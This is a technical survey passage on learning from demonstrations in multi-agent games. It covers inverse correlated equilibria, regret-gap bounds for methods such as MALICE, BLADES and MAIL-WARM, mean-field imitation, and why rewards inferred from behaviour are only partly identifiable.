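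The learner watches a sample of joint actions and has to predict how often each one will occur. It has a list of features for each player and each outcome. As in feature matching, it assumes that utility is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights.

### What a deviation would change

If the features at the one-lane bridge are "I cross first", "I cross second" and "I collide", both drivers have the same weights, (3, 1, −8).

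Suppose a traffic light controls the bridge, and the learner watches ten crossings. A goes first in six of them and B in four. If A instead waited whenever its light was green, both cars would wait, because B's light is red at those times. A would lose its first place in 60 per cent of runs, so its features would change by (−0.6, 0, 0) on average. These changes are the *regret features* of the deviation. Multiplying them by the weights gives A's regret for not deviating, which is −1.8 because deviating would lower A's payoff by 1.8 points.

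The table gives the regret features for the ten crossings and for two possible predictions. In the first prediction, a fair light lets each driver go first 50% of the time. In the second, there is no light and each driver independently goes 50% of the time.

| Deviation | Observed | Fair light | Independent drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waits instead of going | (−0.6, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) |
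| A goes instead of waiting | (0, −0.4, 0.4) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, −0.25, 0.25) |
| B waits instead of going | (−0.4, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) |
| B goes instead of waiting | (0, −0.6, 0.6) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, −0.25, 0.25) |

Obeying also counts as a deviation, with regret features of (0, 0, 0). The regret of a whole pattern of play is the largest regret in its column, so it is never negative.

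### No more regret, whatever the weights

Waugh and colleagues assume that players judge joint play by its regret. If a prediction has no more regret than the observed play under the players' true weights, the players are indifferent between the two. Since the learner does not have those weights, it has to satisfy the condition for all of them:

regret of prediction under w ≤ regret of observed play under w, for every w.

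This condition is called *strong rationality*. If a prediction violates it, then under some weights the players would prefer the observed play, and the learner cannot rule out that those weights are the true ones.

A computer cannot check infinitely many weights one at a time. Waugh and colleagues proved that the condition is equivalent to a finite set of linear constraints. Write r̂_f for the regret features of deviation f under the prediction, and r_j for those of deviation j under the observed play. For every f, there must be numbers η_fj, none of them negative, such that

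r̂_f = Σ_j η_fj r_j and Σ_j η_fj = 1.

Each deviation's regret features under the prediction must be a weighted average of the observed regret features, and this average can include deviations by any of the players. The predictions that meet these constraints form the *inverse correlated equilibrium polytope*.

For one direction of the proof, suppose r̂_f is a weighted average of the observed regret features. Then for any weights w, the regret of f under the prediction is Σ_j η_fj (r_j · w), a weighted average of the observed regrets, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For the other direction, suppose r̂_f is not such an average. Then a flat surface separates it from every such average, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives weights under which f has more regret than any observed deviation.

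The fair light passes the test. For example, (−0.5, 0, 0) is halfway between (−0.6, 0, 0) and (−0.4, 0, 0). The independent drivers fail it because the first regret feature is +0.25 when a driver goes instead of waiting, and no observed deviation has a positive first feature. A driver who cared only about crossing first, with weights (1, 0, 0), would gain 0.25 by deviating from the independent play and nothing by deviating from the observed play.

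The constraints rule out every prediction that includes a collision or a standoff, because neither occurred in the ten crossings. They allow A to go first between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.

### Choosing one prediction

Waugh and colleagues use maximum entropy to choose among the remaining predictions, as Ziebart and colleagues did for a single agent. In the bridge example, this selects the fair light. In general, if the learner can assume only that the true behaviour also satisfies strong rationality, maximum entropy gives the prediction with the lowest worst-case average logarithmic loss, or *log-loss*.

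The prediction has a familiar form:

P(a) = exp( −Σ_f λ_f · r_f(a) ) / Z,

where r_f(a) is the change in features if the players are meant to play a and one of them makes deviation f. The λ_f are the *dual variables*, the multipliers attached to the constraints. Each one is a list of weights on the features, so λ_f · r_f(a) is a regret. Joint actions that players would regret more are therefore less likely.

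The algorithm finds the multipliers by starting with small values and repeating two steps. For each deviation f, it first finds the observed deviation with the most regret under λ_f. It then changes λ_f according to the difference between that deviation's regret features and those of f under the current prediction. A weighted average of the final λ_f estimates the players' utility weights.

In practice, the method allows small violations of the constraints and penalizes them with a coefficient C. C also limits the size of the multipliers. It should be at least the sum of the absolute values of the true weights, which is 12 at the bridge, because a lower C would exclude the true weights.

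### How many observations does it need?

The learner only needs accurate averages of the regret features, not an accurate frequency for each joint action. Let |Φ| be the number of deviations, K the number of features and Δ the largest possible change in any feature. By Hoeffding's inequality,

M ≥ (2/ε²) × log(2|Φ|K/δ)

observations are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that sampling error adds no more than εΔ times the sum of the absolute weights to the prediction's regret.

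If seven drivers each have four routes and four features, there are 16,384 joint actions but at most 7 × 4² = 112 deviations that replace one route with another. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,000 observations. With 14 drivers, the number of joint actions rises to about 268 million, but the formula gives only about 2,100 observations.

This count covers only deviations that replace one action. A driver could also reassign all four routes at once, in 256 ways. The regret of such a plan is the sum of the regrets of at most four single replacements, so a bound on those regrets also bounds the regret of the plan.

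### Predicting the drive home

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game of this size. Seven drivers chose routes home at rush hour, on roads that differed in how easily they got congested. The features were travel time, distance, fuel used and time spent standing still. The drivers mainly wanted to save time and cared a little about fuel. Their true behaviour was an approximate correlated equilibrium, chosen for its high total utility.

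The comparison included three other methods. The first estimated each joint action's probability from how often it had occurred, starting from a uniform guess. The second, a logistic model, predicted outcomes from their features without accounting for what a driver could gain by switching. The third applied single-agent maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to each driver separately.

With few observations, the regret-based method predicted best. It nearly reached its best performance after 16 observations, about one for every thousand possible outcomes. Counting frequencies predicted better only after about 10,000 observations.

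Waugh and colleagues next compared their method with the logistic model in four new games. Frequencies from the old game contain no information about a newly built road, but a learner with utility weights can still make a prediction. The true behaviour had a log-loss of about 2.7 in these games, and lower is better.

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Regret-based method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
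| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The regret-based method was closer to the true behaviour every time, and its advantage was largest on the new highway. But transfer requires the extra assumption that if players have little to gain from deviating in the old game under some set of weights, they also have little to gain in the new one under the same weights. Nothing guarantees this, which is one reason the method allows violations.

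These drivers suited the method well because they shared a utility function that was linear in exactly the features the learner received, and their play was nearly stable. The experiment shows that the method needs little data under those conditions, but not that real commuters meet them. A 2013 extended version of the paper also applied the method to data on Texas hotels, where the true utilities are unknown.

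### When the drivers are not alike

The method assumes that all players have the same weights, which can greatly change its prediction. Suppose A goes first in every observed crossing. The regret features are then (−1, 0, 0) if A waits instead of going and (0, −1, 1) if B goes instead of waiting. The other deviations change nothing, because A never waits and B never goes. Any split between "A first" and "B first" satisfies the constraints, so maximum entropy again predicts a fair light, with B going first half the time, even though the learner has only seen A go first.

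Neither driver could gain by disobeying the fair light, but A's average payoff has dropped from 3 points to 2. Under Waugh and colleagues' assumption, A is indifferent to this drop, which is hard to believe of a real driver. Tang and colleagues' theorem says that matching regret also matches payoffs, but it requires the regret comparison to hold for every possible reward. It does not apply here because the three features treat the drivers alike, so they cannot express a reward for A in particular.

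A designer who knows why A goes first can fix the problem. If A is an ambulance, adding the feature "an ambulance crosses first" makes the method predict that A always goes first. The designer could also give each driver separate weights, but then the learner can no longer combine evidence from both drivers. In the first example, where A went first in six crossings out of ten, separate weights would permit only one prediction, the same split as in the sample, with 60 per cent for A and 40 for B.

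### When the observed play is not stable

Strong rationality compares the prediction with the observed play, so it only guarantees that the prediction is at least as stable as that play. If the observed drivers ignored each other and each went half the time, a driver could gain 1.5 points by always waiting, and a driver may be able to gain just as much by deviating from the prediction.

Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, tested related methods on simulated cars at a junction without traffic lights. When the drivers followed private recommendations drawn from a correlated equilibrium, a method that assumed such an equilibrium predicted their decisions with 86.4 per cent accuracy. When the drivers acted without coordination, that method no longer fitted the data well, and a model in which each driver responds noisily to the other's last action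 was 72.6 per cent accurate. So assuming an equilibrium helps a lot when the players are coordinated, but can mislead the learner otherwise.

Methods based on regret are less sensitive to small errors in the data. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) uses the same regret features to fit a single set of weights, choosing those that minimise the players' total gain from deviating. The weights must sum to a fixed number, because otherwise setting them all to zero would fit perfectly. In simulations of 20 firms selling in seven markets, a standard method that relies on the slopes of the utility functions became much less accurate once the noise exceeded about 5 per cent of the firms' output, and when there was a lot of noise, more data made it worse. The regret-based fit lost accuracy gradually, and more data improved it.

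### From one move to many

A game with a sequence of states can be rewritten as a one-shot game in which each player chooses a whole policy as a single action. The number of possible actions can then be very large. A driver who passes 20 bridges and can go or wait at each has about a million deterministic policies, and about a trillion ways to replace one with another. Yet for two drivers, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on observations rises only from about 1,400 at one bridge to about 6,600 at 20.

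It also matters when the players learn what to do. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a player who can take a guaranteed 1.25 points or continue to a second stage, where a coordinator picks with equal probability between outcomes worth 2 points and 1 point to that player. A player who learns the coordinator's choice only in the second stage should continue, since continuing averages 1.5 points. But a player who receives the whole policy in advance can take the 1.25 whenever the second stage would bring only 1. This deviation gains 0.125 points on average, so always continuing is stable only if the player doesn't know the choice in advance. Anagnostides and colleagues found an efficient way to compute approximate equilibria that remain stable even when players see their whole policy beforehand, provided the number of players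 is fixed and the rewards are known.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey) extends the maximum-entropy choice to games with states. It defines a unique correlated equilibrium that minimises the worst-case log-loss when predicting the players' actions. This settles which equilibrium to predict in a given game, but an apprentice would still need data to compute regret features.

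In the rewritten game, one observation would have to be a complete policy for every player, including what each would do in states that nobody reached. A recorded run contains only the actions the players took. This makes no difference at a single bridge. If A went and B waited, A can work out the payoff it would have received by waiting, because B's action was already fixed. With several steps, B can react to what A does, and the run doesn't show how B would have reacted if A had acted differently.

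In the example of the two robots at the charger, with power received as the only feature, robot 1's regret feature for moving in front is −4.5 if robot 2 blocks it and +4.5 if robot 2 gives way. The demonstrations do not show which value is right.

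## What extra information makes the copied play stable?

To copy the two robots at the charger safely, a learner has to find out what robot 2's expert would do if robot 1 moved in front. The learner can see this in the demonstrations if robot 1 sometimes moves in front, or it can ask the expert. In some games the learner doesn't need the answer, or can infer it from similar situations.

### Demonstrations that include slips

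Suppose the expert controlling robot 1 mistakenly moves in front in the first hour of one run out of 100. Robot 1 is then in front for the other nine hours of that run, or 0.9 per cent of all recorded hours. A copy of robot 2 that gives way in all of those hours still agrees with the expert 99.1 per cent of the time, but robot 1 can gain nearly 4.5 points by moving in front in every run.

Tang and colleagues make two assumptions under which a small average error does limit the gain from deviating. The first, *β-coverage*, is that the experts spend at least a share β of their time in each state. β is 0.009 in the charger example. The second, *u-recoverability*, is that one wrong action changes an agent's total by at most u points if everyone then plays as the experts do, except possibly one agent that keeps deviating. Like μ in the bound for DAgger, u can range from a small number to order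 H, the number of steps.

If joint cloning has an average error of ε in the states the experts visit, the regret gap is then at most of order

εuH/β.

A deviating agent may be able to keep the group in one state all the time, whereas the experts spend at least a share β of their time in that state. The error during the deviation is therefore at most 1/β times the average error. Each error lowers the score by at most u points, and there are H steps.

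Tang and colleagues give an example in which the gap is this large, and they prove the same bound for matching occupancy measures. With several agents, matching therefore loses the advantage over cloning that it has with a single agent.

The factor 1/β is at least the number of states, so in a game with a million states it is at least a million. MALICE (Multi-agent Aggregation of Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) removes it by giving rare states more weight. Each round has four steps:

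1. For every agent and every way it could deviate, run the current policy in the simulator with that agent deviating, and record how often each state occurs.
2. Weight each demonstrated state by its frequency in those runs divided by its frequency in the demonstrations.
3. Compute the cloning error with each set of weights, and keep the largest.
4. Update the policy to keep this error low across all rounds so far.

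If robot 1 always moves in front, it spends 90 per cent of the hours there, compared with 0.9 per cent in the demonstrations. Those hours therefore get a weight of 100, which raises the copy's error from 0.009 to 0.9. If MALICE reduces the largest reweighted error to ε, the regret gap is at most of order εuH.

MALICE still needs demonstrations of every state, since it cannot reweight a state that never appears in them. A state that appears only a few times gets a large weight but provides little evidence. Tang and colleagues do not calculate how many demonstrations would reduce the reweighted error to a given level.

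Real experts provide this kind of coverage only when they make mistakes. Drivers cut in on each other often enough that recordings show how other drivers respond, but few recordings show what happens after someone deliberately drives into another car.

### Which states do the demonstrations need?

The demonstrations can leave out states that nobody has a reason to visit. For two-player zero-sum games, Freihaut and colleagues consider a player who uses the best response to the opponent's copy, but plays it against the expert opponent. For each state, they divide how often it occurs in that match by how often it occurs in the demonstrations. The largest such ratio for player 1 plus the largest for player 2 is the *concentrability coefficient* C. With N demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, cloning has a Nash gap of at most

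C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √( |S||A| log²(2|S|/δ) / N ),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions available to the player with more of them. Each ratio is at most 1/β and may be much smaller, and states outside these matches can be missing entirely.

The bound is loose. In a game with 72 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, where no player can win more than 10 points, the bound requires about 47 billion demonstrations to guarantee a Nash gap of 1 with 95 per cent probability. This assumes C = 2, its lowest possible value, and doubling C quadruples the number.

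C is also hard to check in advance, because it depends on the best response to a copy that the learner has not yet made. A guarantee before training has to use C_max, the largest coefficient that any copy could produce, which is difficult to calculate even for simple grid games. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from recordings needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations to reach a Nash gap of ε. Cloning needs at most on the order of C_max²/ε², so no such method can improve on cloning's dependence on ε. If C_max is infinite, the learner needs another source of information.

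Recordings of several equilibria could supply the extra information, because together they cover more states. In the 72-state race to a corner, demonstrations from a mixture of equilibria lowered the clone's Nash gap, but adding more of these demonstrations did not bring the gap to zero. Such recordings may also be hard to find, because real groups tend to settle on one convention, such as always letting the same robot go first.

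### Asking the expert about deviations

BLADES (Bend Learner, Aggregate Datasets of Expert Suggestions) is Tang and colleagues' extension of DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. In each round, BLADES runs the current policy with each possible deviation by each agent, queries the expert for the right actions in the states reached, and trains on the answers. If the learned policy's largest error under any deviation is ε, the regret gap is at most of order εuH, without any coverage assumption.

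BLADES and MALICE both have to go through every possible deviation. A driver who passes 20 bridges has about a trillion possible deviations, and each further bridge multiplies that number by four. Tang and colleagues present both algorithms as idealised and leave practical versions to future work.

Freihaut and colleagues avoid this search by concentrating on the most profitable deviation. Their first algorithm, MAIL-BRO (Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Best Response Oracle), assumes access to an *oracle*, a program that returns the best response to any policy. In each round, it does the following for each player:

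1. Get the opponent's best response to the player's current copy from the oracle.
2. Run the copy against that opponent and stop at a random step.
3. Ask the player's expert for an action in the state where the run stopped.
4. Make that action more likely in the copy.

The last step multiplies the probability of each action a in that state by

exp( −η(π(a|s) − 1[a is the expert's action]) )

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here η is the step size, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

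Suppose the copy of robot 2 blocks only 20 per cent of the time when robot 1 moves in front. Robot 1's best response is then to move in front. If the run stops while robot 1 is there, the expert answers "block", and with η = 1 the copy's probability of blocking rises to 55 per cent. Robot 1 gains from moving in front only if that probability is below one half, so a single answer removes its reason to deviate.

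MAIL-BRO reaches an expected Nash gap of ε after on the order of ε⁻⁴ queries, so halving the target gap takes 16 times as many. But its best-response oracle needs the rewards, which the apprentice doesn't have. People who try to exploit the copy for their own benefit could partly replace the oracle, because they can pursue what they want without writing it down.

The second algorithm, MURMAIL (Maximum Uncertainty Response Multi-Agent Imitation Learning), needs no oracle. It trains an opponent to seek out states where the copy and the expert disagree most. The opponent's reward in state s is

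Σ_a ( π_expert(a|s) − π(a|s) )².

The learner does not have the expert's probabilities, but it can estimate this reward by asking the expert twice in the same state. If the answers are A and A′, the estimate

1[A = A′] − 2π(A|s) + Σ_a π(a|s)²

equals the reward on average. When the expert always blocks and the copy blocks 20 per cent of the time, the estimate is 1 − 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.28, which matches 0.8² + 0.8². An opponent that maximises this reward encounters at least as much disagreement as the most profitable deviation would. Once it can find very little, no deviation can gain much.

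However, training this opponent also requires expert queries. MURMAIL runs for on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds with on the order of ε⁻⁴ practice steps in each, so it makes on the order of ε⁻⁸ queries in total. Halving the target ε multiplies the number of queries by 256.

In October 2025, Freihaut and colleagues reduced this to order ε⁻² with MAIL-WARM, which separates exploring from copying. The expert plays one side throughout. For each state and time step, the other side learns a policy that reaches that state at that step as often as possible. The learner then records N new runs in which the other side chooses among these policies at random, and clones the expert from the recordings. It repeats the process with the sides swapped. The exploration does not depend on the current copy, so it need not restart whenever the copy changes. Halving ε takes four times as many of these recordings, and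 no method can improve on that rate.

The guarantees still require an impractical number of queries. For a ten-step game with 72 states and four actions, MURMAIL needs about 3 × 10²² queries to reach a Nash gap of 1 and MAIL-WARM needs about 2 × 10¹⁴, by the formulas without their constants and logarithms. MAIL-WARM's expert must also play during the exploration stage, whose length grows with 1/ε. In the 72-state race, both methods reduced the Nash gap as the number of queries grew, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

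The expert in those tests was a program that had solved the game. An old version of a navigation app could also answer many questions, if it still runs. A person might answer only a few hundred, and might not know what they would do in a situation they have never faced.

### Using features to fill the gaps

These query bounds grow with the number of states because the learner treats every state as unrelated to the others. Someone who has seen a robot block another at one charger can guess what it would do at the next. Viano and colleagues formalise this kind of inference with *linear Markov games*. The learner has d features φ(s, a) for each state and action. While the other players follow the experts, each action's expected reward and its chance of leading to a state s′ must both be weighted sums of those features:

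expected reward = w · φ(s, a)

chance of reaching s′ = M(s′) · φ(s, a).

The long-run value of an action is then also a weighted sum of its features, so what the learner finds out in one state helps it in other states with similar features.

The demonstrations now have to cover the features that a deviation would produce, but not necessarily the states it would visit. Let x be the average features during a deviation and Λ the average of φφᵀ in the demonstrations. The new coefficient is the largest value of √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), which is high if a deviation produces combinations of features that are rare in the demonstrations. The bound on the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows with d times the square of this coefficient and does not include the number of states.

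Good features group situations together without hiding important differences. If all states and actions had the same single feature, the coefficient would be 1, its lowest possible value. But that feature could describe only a game in which the current state and action have no effect on what happens next.

When the available features leave gaps, the learner can again explore against the expert, this time seeking combinations of features it has rarely seen. For a fixed number of steps, this takes on the order of d⁴/ε² queries, where d is the number of features. In the 72-state race, replacing 288 separate state–action features with 80 features based on similarities between positions reduces d⁴ by a factor of about 170. The Nash gap fell faster with the smaller set.

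Viano and colleagues also built a neural network version, DQN-Explore-BC, and tested it on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four with perfect solvers as the experts. In Tic-Tac-Toe, it minimised the Nash gap, while plain cloning failed to. Finding the exact Nash gap in Connect Four requires too much computation, so they measured how often the learned first player beat the same kinds of opponent that the clone had faced.

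| Opponent | Cloning | DQN-Explore-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to beat the learner | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

Asking the expert helped against every opponent, but the learner still won only slightly more than one game in five against the trained opponent, while a perfect first player would win every game. A human champion would also be a less reliable expert than the solver, because exploration leads to odd positions in which people make mistakes.

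### Games where the best policy barely depends on the others

A policy is *dominant* if it is the best choice for a player whatever the other players do. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, it is dominant to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if all n experts have dominant policies and each copy has a cloning error of at most ε, then

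Nash gap ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)².

The proof works because a player's most profitable deviation is always to play like its expert. The Nash gap is therefore what one player gains by switching from its copy to its expert's policy while the others remain copies. If all players start as experts, replacing the other n − 1 with copies changes the player's value by at most (n − 1)ε/(1 − γ)², and replacing all n changes it by at most nε/(1 − γ)². The gain is at most the sum of these two changes, which is slightly less than the bound. With two players and γ = 0.9, a cloning error of 0.0025, on a scale from 0 to 2, guarantees a Nash gap of at most 1.

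This approach needs only ordinary demonstrations. The auction's designer can tell from the rules that honest bidding is dominant, without knowing what the item is worth to anyone. But the result does not apply to the bridge or the charger, where each agent's best policy depends on what the other does.

Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to games where the best response changes only a little when the other players change slightly. Let δ(ε) be the most that a best response can differ from the expert's policy, on average over the states the experts visit, when the other players' copies have an error of up to ε. Then

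Nash gap ≤ (2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)².

At the one-lane bridge, δ depends on which equilibrium the experts play. If A always goes and B always waits, small errors leave δ at zero, because A should still go as long as B's copy goes less than a quarter of the time, and B should still wait as long as A's copy goes more than a quarter of the time. If each driver goes with probability 1/4, the slightest error in one driver's copy can make it best for the other to always go, and δ jumps to 1.5 out of a possible 2. Yet if B's copy goes 24 per cent of the time, A gains only 0.09 points by always going, so this bound can be far too pessimistic.

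Calculating δ requires knowing the rewards. Bergerault and colleagues knew them in their test, a game of tag on a six-cell grid. They added noise to equilibrium policies and found that δ and the Nash gap tended to rise together. Experts who chose actions more randomly had a smaller δ. Models of human behaviour often include such randomness, so the guarantees may be better for human experts than for perfect players. However, a smaller δ lowers the bound on the Nash gap, not necessarily the gap itself.

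### Crowds that ignore any one agent

Robot 1 stays where it is because robot 2's expert would react if it moved, but in a city, nobody changes their route because one commuter did. Mean-field games are the limiting case, in which one agent has no effect on the crowd. Nobody reacts to a single agent's deviation, so an exact copy of an equilibrium is also an equilibrium. A slightly wrong copy is still a danger, because the crowd changes when every agent uses it.

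Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, first consider games in which the crowd affects only the rewards. A beach might be less pleasant when it is crowded but no harder to reach. A cloning error of ε then leads to a Nash gap of at most

H²(r_max + 2L_r)ε,

where r_max is the largest reward and L_r measures how strongly rewards depend on the crowd. For matching occupancy measures, H² becomes H.

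If the crowd also affects where agents end up, as in a traffic jam, errors can compound. Ramponi and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has a good state and a bad one that nobody can leave. The expert always chooses the safe action in the good state, but that action is more likely to fail when more agents are in the bad state. Suppose the copy makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, and the safe action's chance of failing equals the share of agents already in the bad state. After ten steps, one copy in a crowd of experts has about a 10 per cent chance of being in the bad state. If everybody uses the copy, practically the whole crowd is in the bad state by then.

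The cloning bound for such games includes the factor (1 + L_P)^H, where L_P measures how strongly the crowd affects transitions. It therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps. Matching the expert's occupancy measure while practising in the *experts'* crowd has the same problem. If the learner practises in a crowd of its own copies, the bound falls to

( (2L_r + r_max)H + 3L_P r_max H² )ε.

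With 100 steps, L_P = 0.1, r_max = 1 and L_r = 0, this is 3,100ε, compared with about 2.8 million ε for cloning. The two values of ε measure different errors, and Ramponi and colleagues do not prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable. But the order was the same in their simulation, where matching in the learner's own crowd always did best of the three. Likewise, in the traffic experiments, copies trained together drove better than copies of a driver trained among recorded cars.

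In each round of this kind of matching, the learner must find the best policy for everyone to adopt at once, which is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Ramponi and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* adds random shocks that affect many agents at once. The experts respond to how the crowd shifts, so the learner must observe the crowd too. The bounds are again exponential for cloning and polynomial for matching, and they also grow with how sharply the experts react to the crowd. In three simulated games, policies that ignored the crowd failed to reproduce the equilibrium.

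Mean-field matching requires only ordinary recordings of the experts, but the designer also needs a simulator that shows how the crowd would respond to a policy nobody has used before.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Information needed | Guarantee | Computing cost | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with β-coverage | Demonstrations of every state | Regret gap of order εuH/β for error ε | Low | None of this bound |
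| MALICE | The same, plus a simulator | Regret gap of order εuH for reweighted error ε | Exponential in the number of states | None |
| Cloning with finite C | Demonstrations of the states that best responses reach | Nash gap of order C/√N | Low | Small games |
| BLADES | Expert answers for every deviation, simulator | Regret gap of order εuH for error ε | Exponential in the number of states | None |
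| MAIL-BRO | Expert answers, best-response oracle | Nash gap ε after order ε⁻⁴ queries | Polynomial, apart from the oracle | Not in the main experiments |
| MURMAIL | Expert answers | Nash gap ε after order ε⁻⁸ queries | Polynomial | Small games |
| MAIL-WARM | An expert who plays one side on request | Nash gap ε after order ε⁻² queries | Polynomial | 72-state race |
| Linear Markov games with queries | Suitable features, expert answers | Nash gap ε after order d⁴/ε² queries | Polynomial in d | 72-state race; neural version on two board games |
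| Dominant policies | Knowledge that each expert's policy is dominant | Nash gap at most 2nε/(1 − γ)² for error ε | Low | Six-cell tag, for the extension |
| Mean-field matching | Recordings of a large crowd, crowd simulator | Nash gap of order H²ε for error ε | A crowd-wide control problem each round | Two-state simulation; three games with shocks |

An informal version of MAIL-WARM may be the most realistic option for a small group with a human expert. In the round-robin demonstrations described earlier, a person controls one robot while its teammates run their current policies. If a teammate were made to misbehave, the recordings would include the person's reactions. A few such sessions would not meet the conditions of any of the theorems, but a single run at the charger would be enough to show the block.

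## What does the learner know about the experts' goals, and when does it matter?

If the learner knew the goal of the expert controlling robot 2, it might work out that this expert would block robot 1 at the charger without seeing it demonstrated. A goal applies in every situation, including those the demonstrations leave out. But the learner has to infer goals from behaviour, and many goals lead to the same behaviour.

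### Goals that leave no trace

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward of zero in every state is consistent with any demonstration, because every policy is then optimal. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best policy unchanged.

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) write the condition as

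(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state. P_π contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and P_a contains those for an agent that takes action a in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition means that taking action a once and then following the expert's policy is never better than following that policy throughout. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies this condition.

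Demonstrations also can't reveal the weight on a feature that has the same value whatever the agent does. Suppose the delivery robot always carries a parcel, and a feature equals 1 whenever it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, a weight of w on that feature adds 10w to the value of every policy, so no demonstration can show whether w is positive or negative.

Something similar happened in the fifth driving style of the highway experiment, in which the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. Abbeel and Ng reported that the learned policy came from weights of +0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane, and +0.0094 for collisions. The algorithm's weights point from its current mixture of policies towards the expert, so the small positive weight on collisions means only that the driver collided a little more often than that mixture did,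 not that the driver wanted to collide.

At the car's fixed speed, anyone who stayed in the middle lane hit whatever was there. With the published weights, swerving onto the verge lowers the reward by about 0.82 for every step spent there. If only road position and collisions mattered, a driver with a weight of −0.5 on collisions would still have stayed in the lane and collided. The demonstration could therefore have come from a driver who dislikes collisions or from one who enjoys them. The difference would matter in a car with brakes, because the driver could stay in the lane without hitting anyone.

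### Two goals that part ways after roadworks

*Potential-based shaping* is a less obvious way to change a reward without changing behaviour. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Over a whole run, every potential after the first enters twice with opposite signs and cancels out. The value of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(starting state), and the best policy stays the same. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

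Suppose the delivery robot starts at a fork. Turning left takes it to a lane, and its next step reaches the customer and ends the run. Turning right takes it to a dead end, and its next step leads back to the fork. The operator cares only about delivering the parcel, which earns a reward of 1, and always turns left. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best achievable value is 1 from the lane, 0.9 from the fork and 0.81 from the dead end. Using these values as potentials gives a second reward.

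| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at the fork | 0 | 0 |
| Turn right at the fork | 0 | −0.171 |
| Lane to customer | 1 | 0 |
| Dead end to fork | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for turning right, for example, is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The best policy under both rewards is to turn left, so the operator's demonstrations fit both.

Then roadworks swap the two exits, so that turning left leads to the dead end and turning right leads to the lane. Under the true reward, the robot should turn right, which has a value of 0.9. Under the shaped reward, turning right still gives −0.171 and every other action gives 0, so the best policy is to turn left every time. The robot goes back and forth between the fork and the dead end and never delivers the parcel.

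The shaped reward fails because it penalizes an action that was bad only because of where it used to lead. If the learner had instead penalized moving from the fork to the dead end, whichever turn causes that move, the robot would have turned right after the roadworks.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that training naturally leads to this. If the reward in the paper's adversarial method can depend freely on state and action, the optimal reward is like the shaped one, which measures how much worse each action is than the best action in the training environment.

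How much freedom remains in general? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this for experts whose choices are partly random, as in the maximum-entropy model. Suppose the learner has the expert's exact action probabilities π(a|s). Pick any function v that gives each state a number. Then

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[ v(next state) ]

is a reward that produces exactly this policy, where λ measures how random the choices are. In a world with 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the other 100 are free.

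When outcomes involve chance, rewards that depend on the next state can also differ without changing the average reward. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens half the time. An open door is worth 1 and a closed one 0. A reward of −9 for open and 10 for closed has the same average, 0.5, so it leads to the same behaviour. If the door is repaired and opens 90 per cent of the time, the true average rises to 0.9 but the other falls to −7.1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can have any average at all in the new environment. The proof needs rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not cover Abbeel and Ng's rewards, which depend only on the current one.

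### When the learner can do without the goal

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for the designer's intended use. Skalse and colleagues apply this test to many kinds of data and find that most, including demonstrations by an optimal expert, are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. An exception is error-free comparisons between runs in an environment that involves chance. These can rank a good outcome, a middling one and a bad one, but they don't show whether an even gamble between the good and the bad is better than the middling one.

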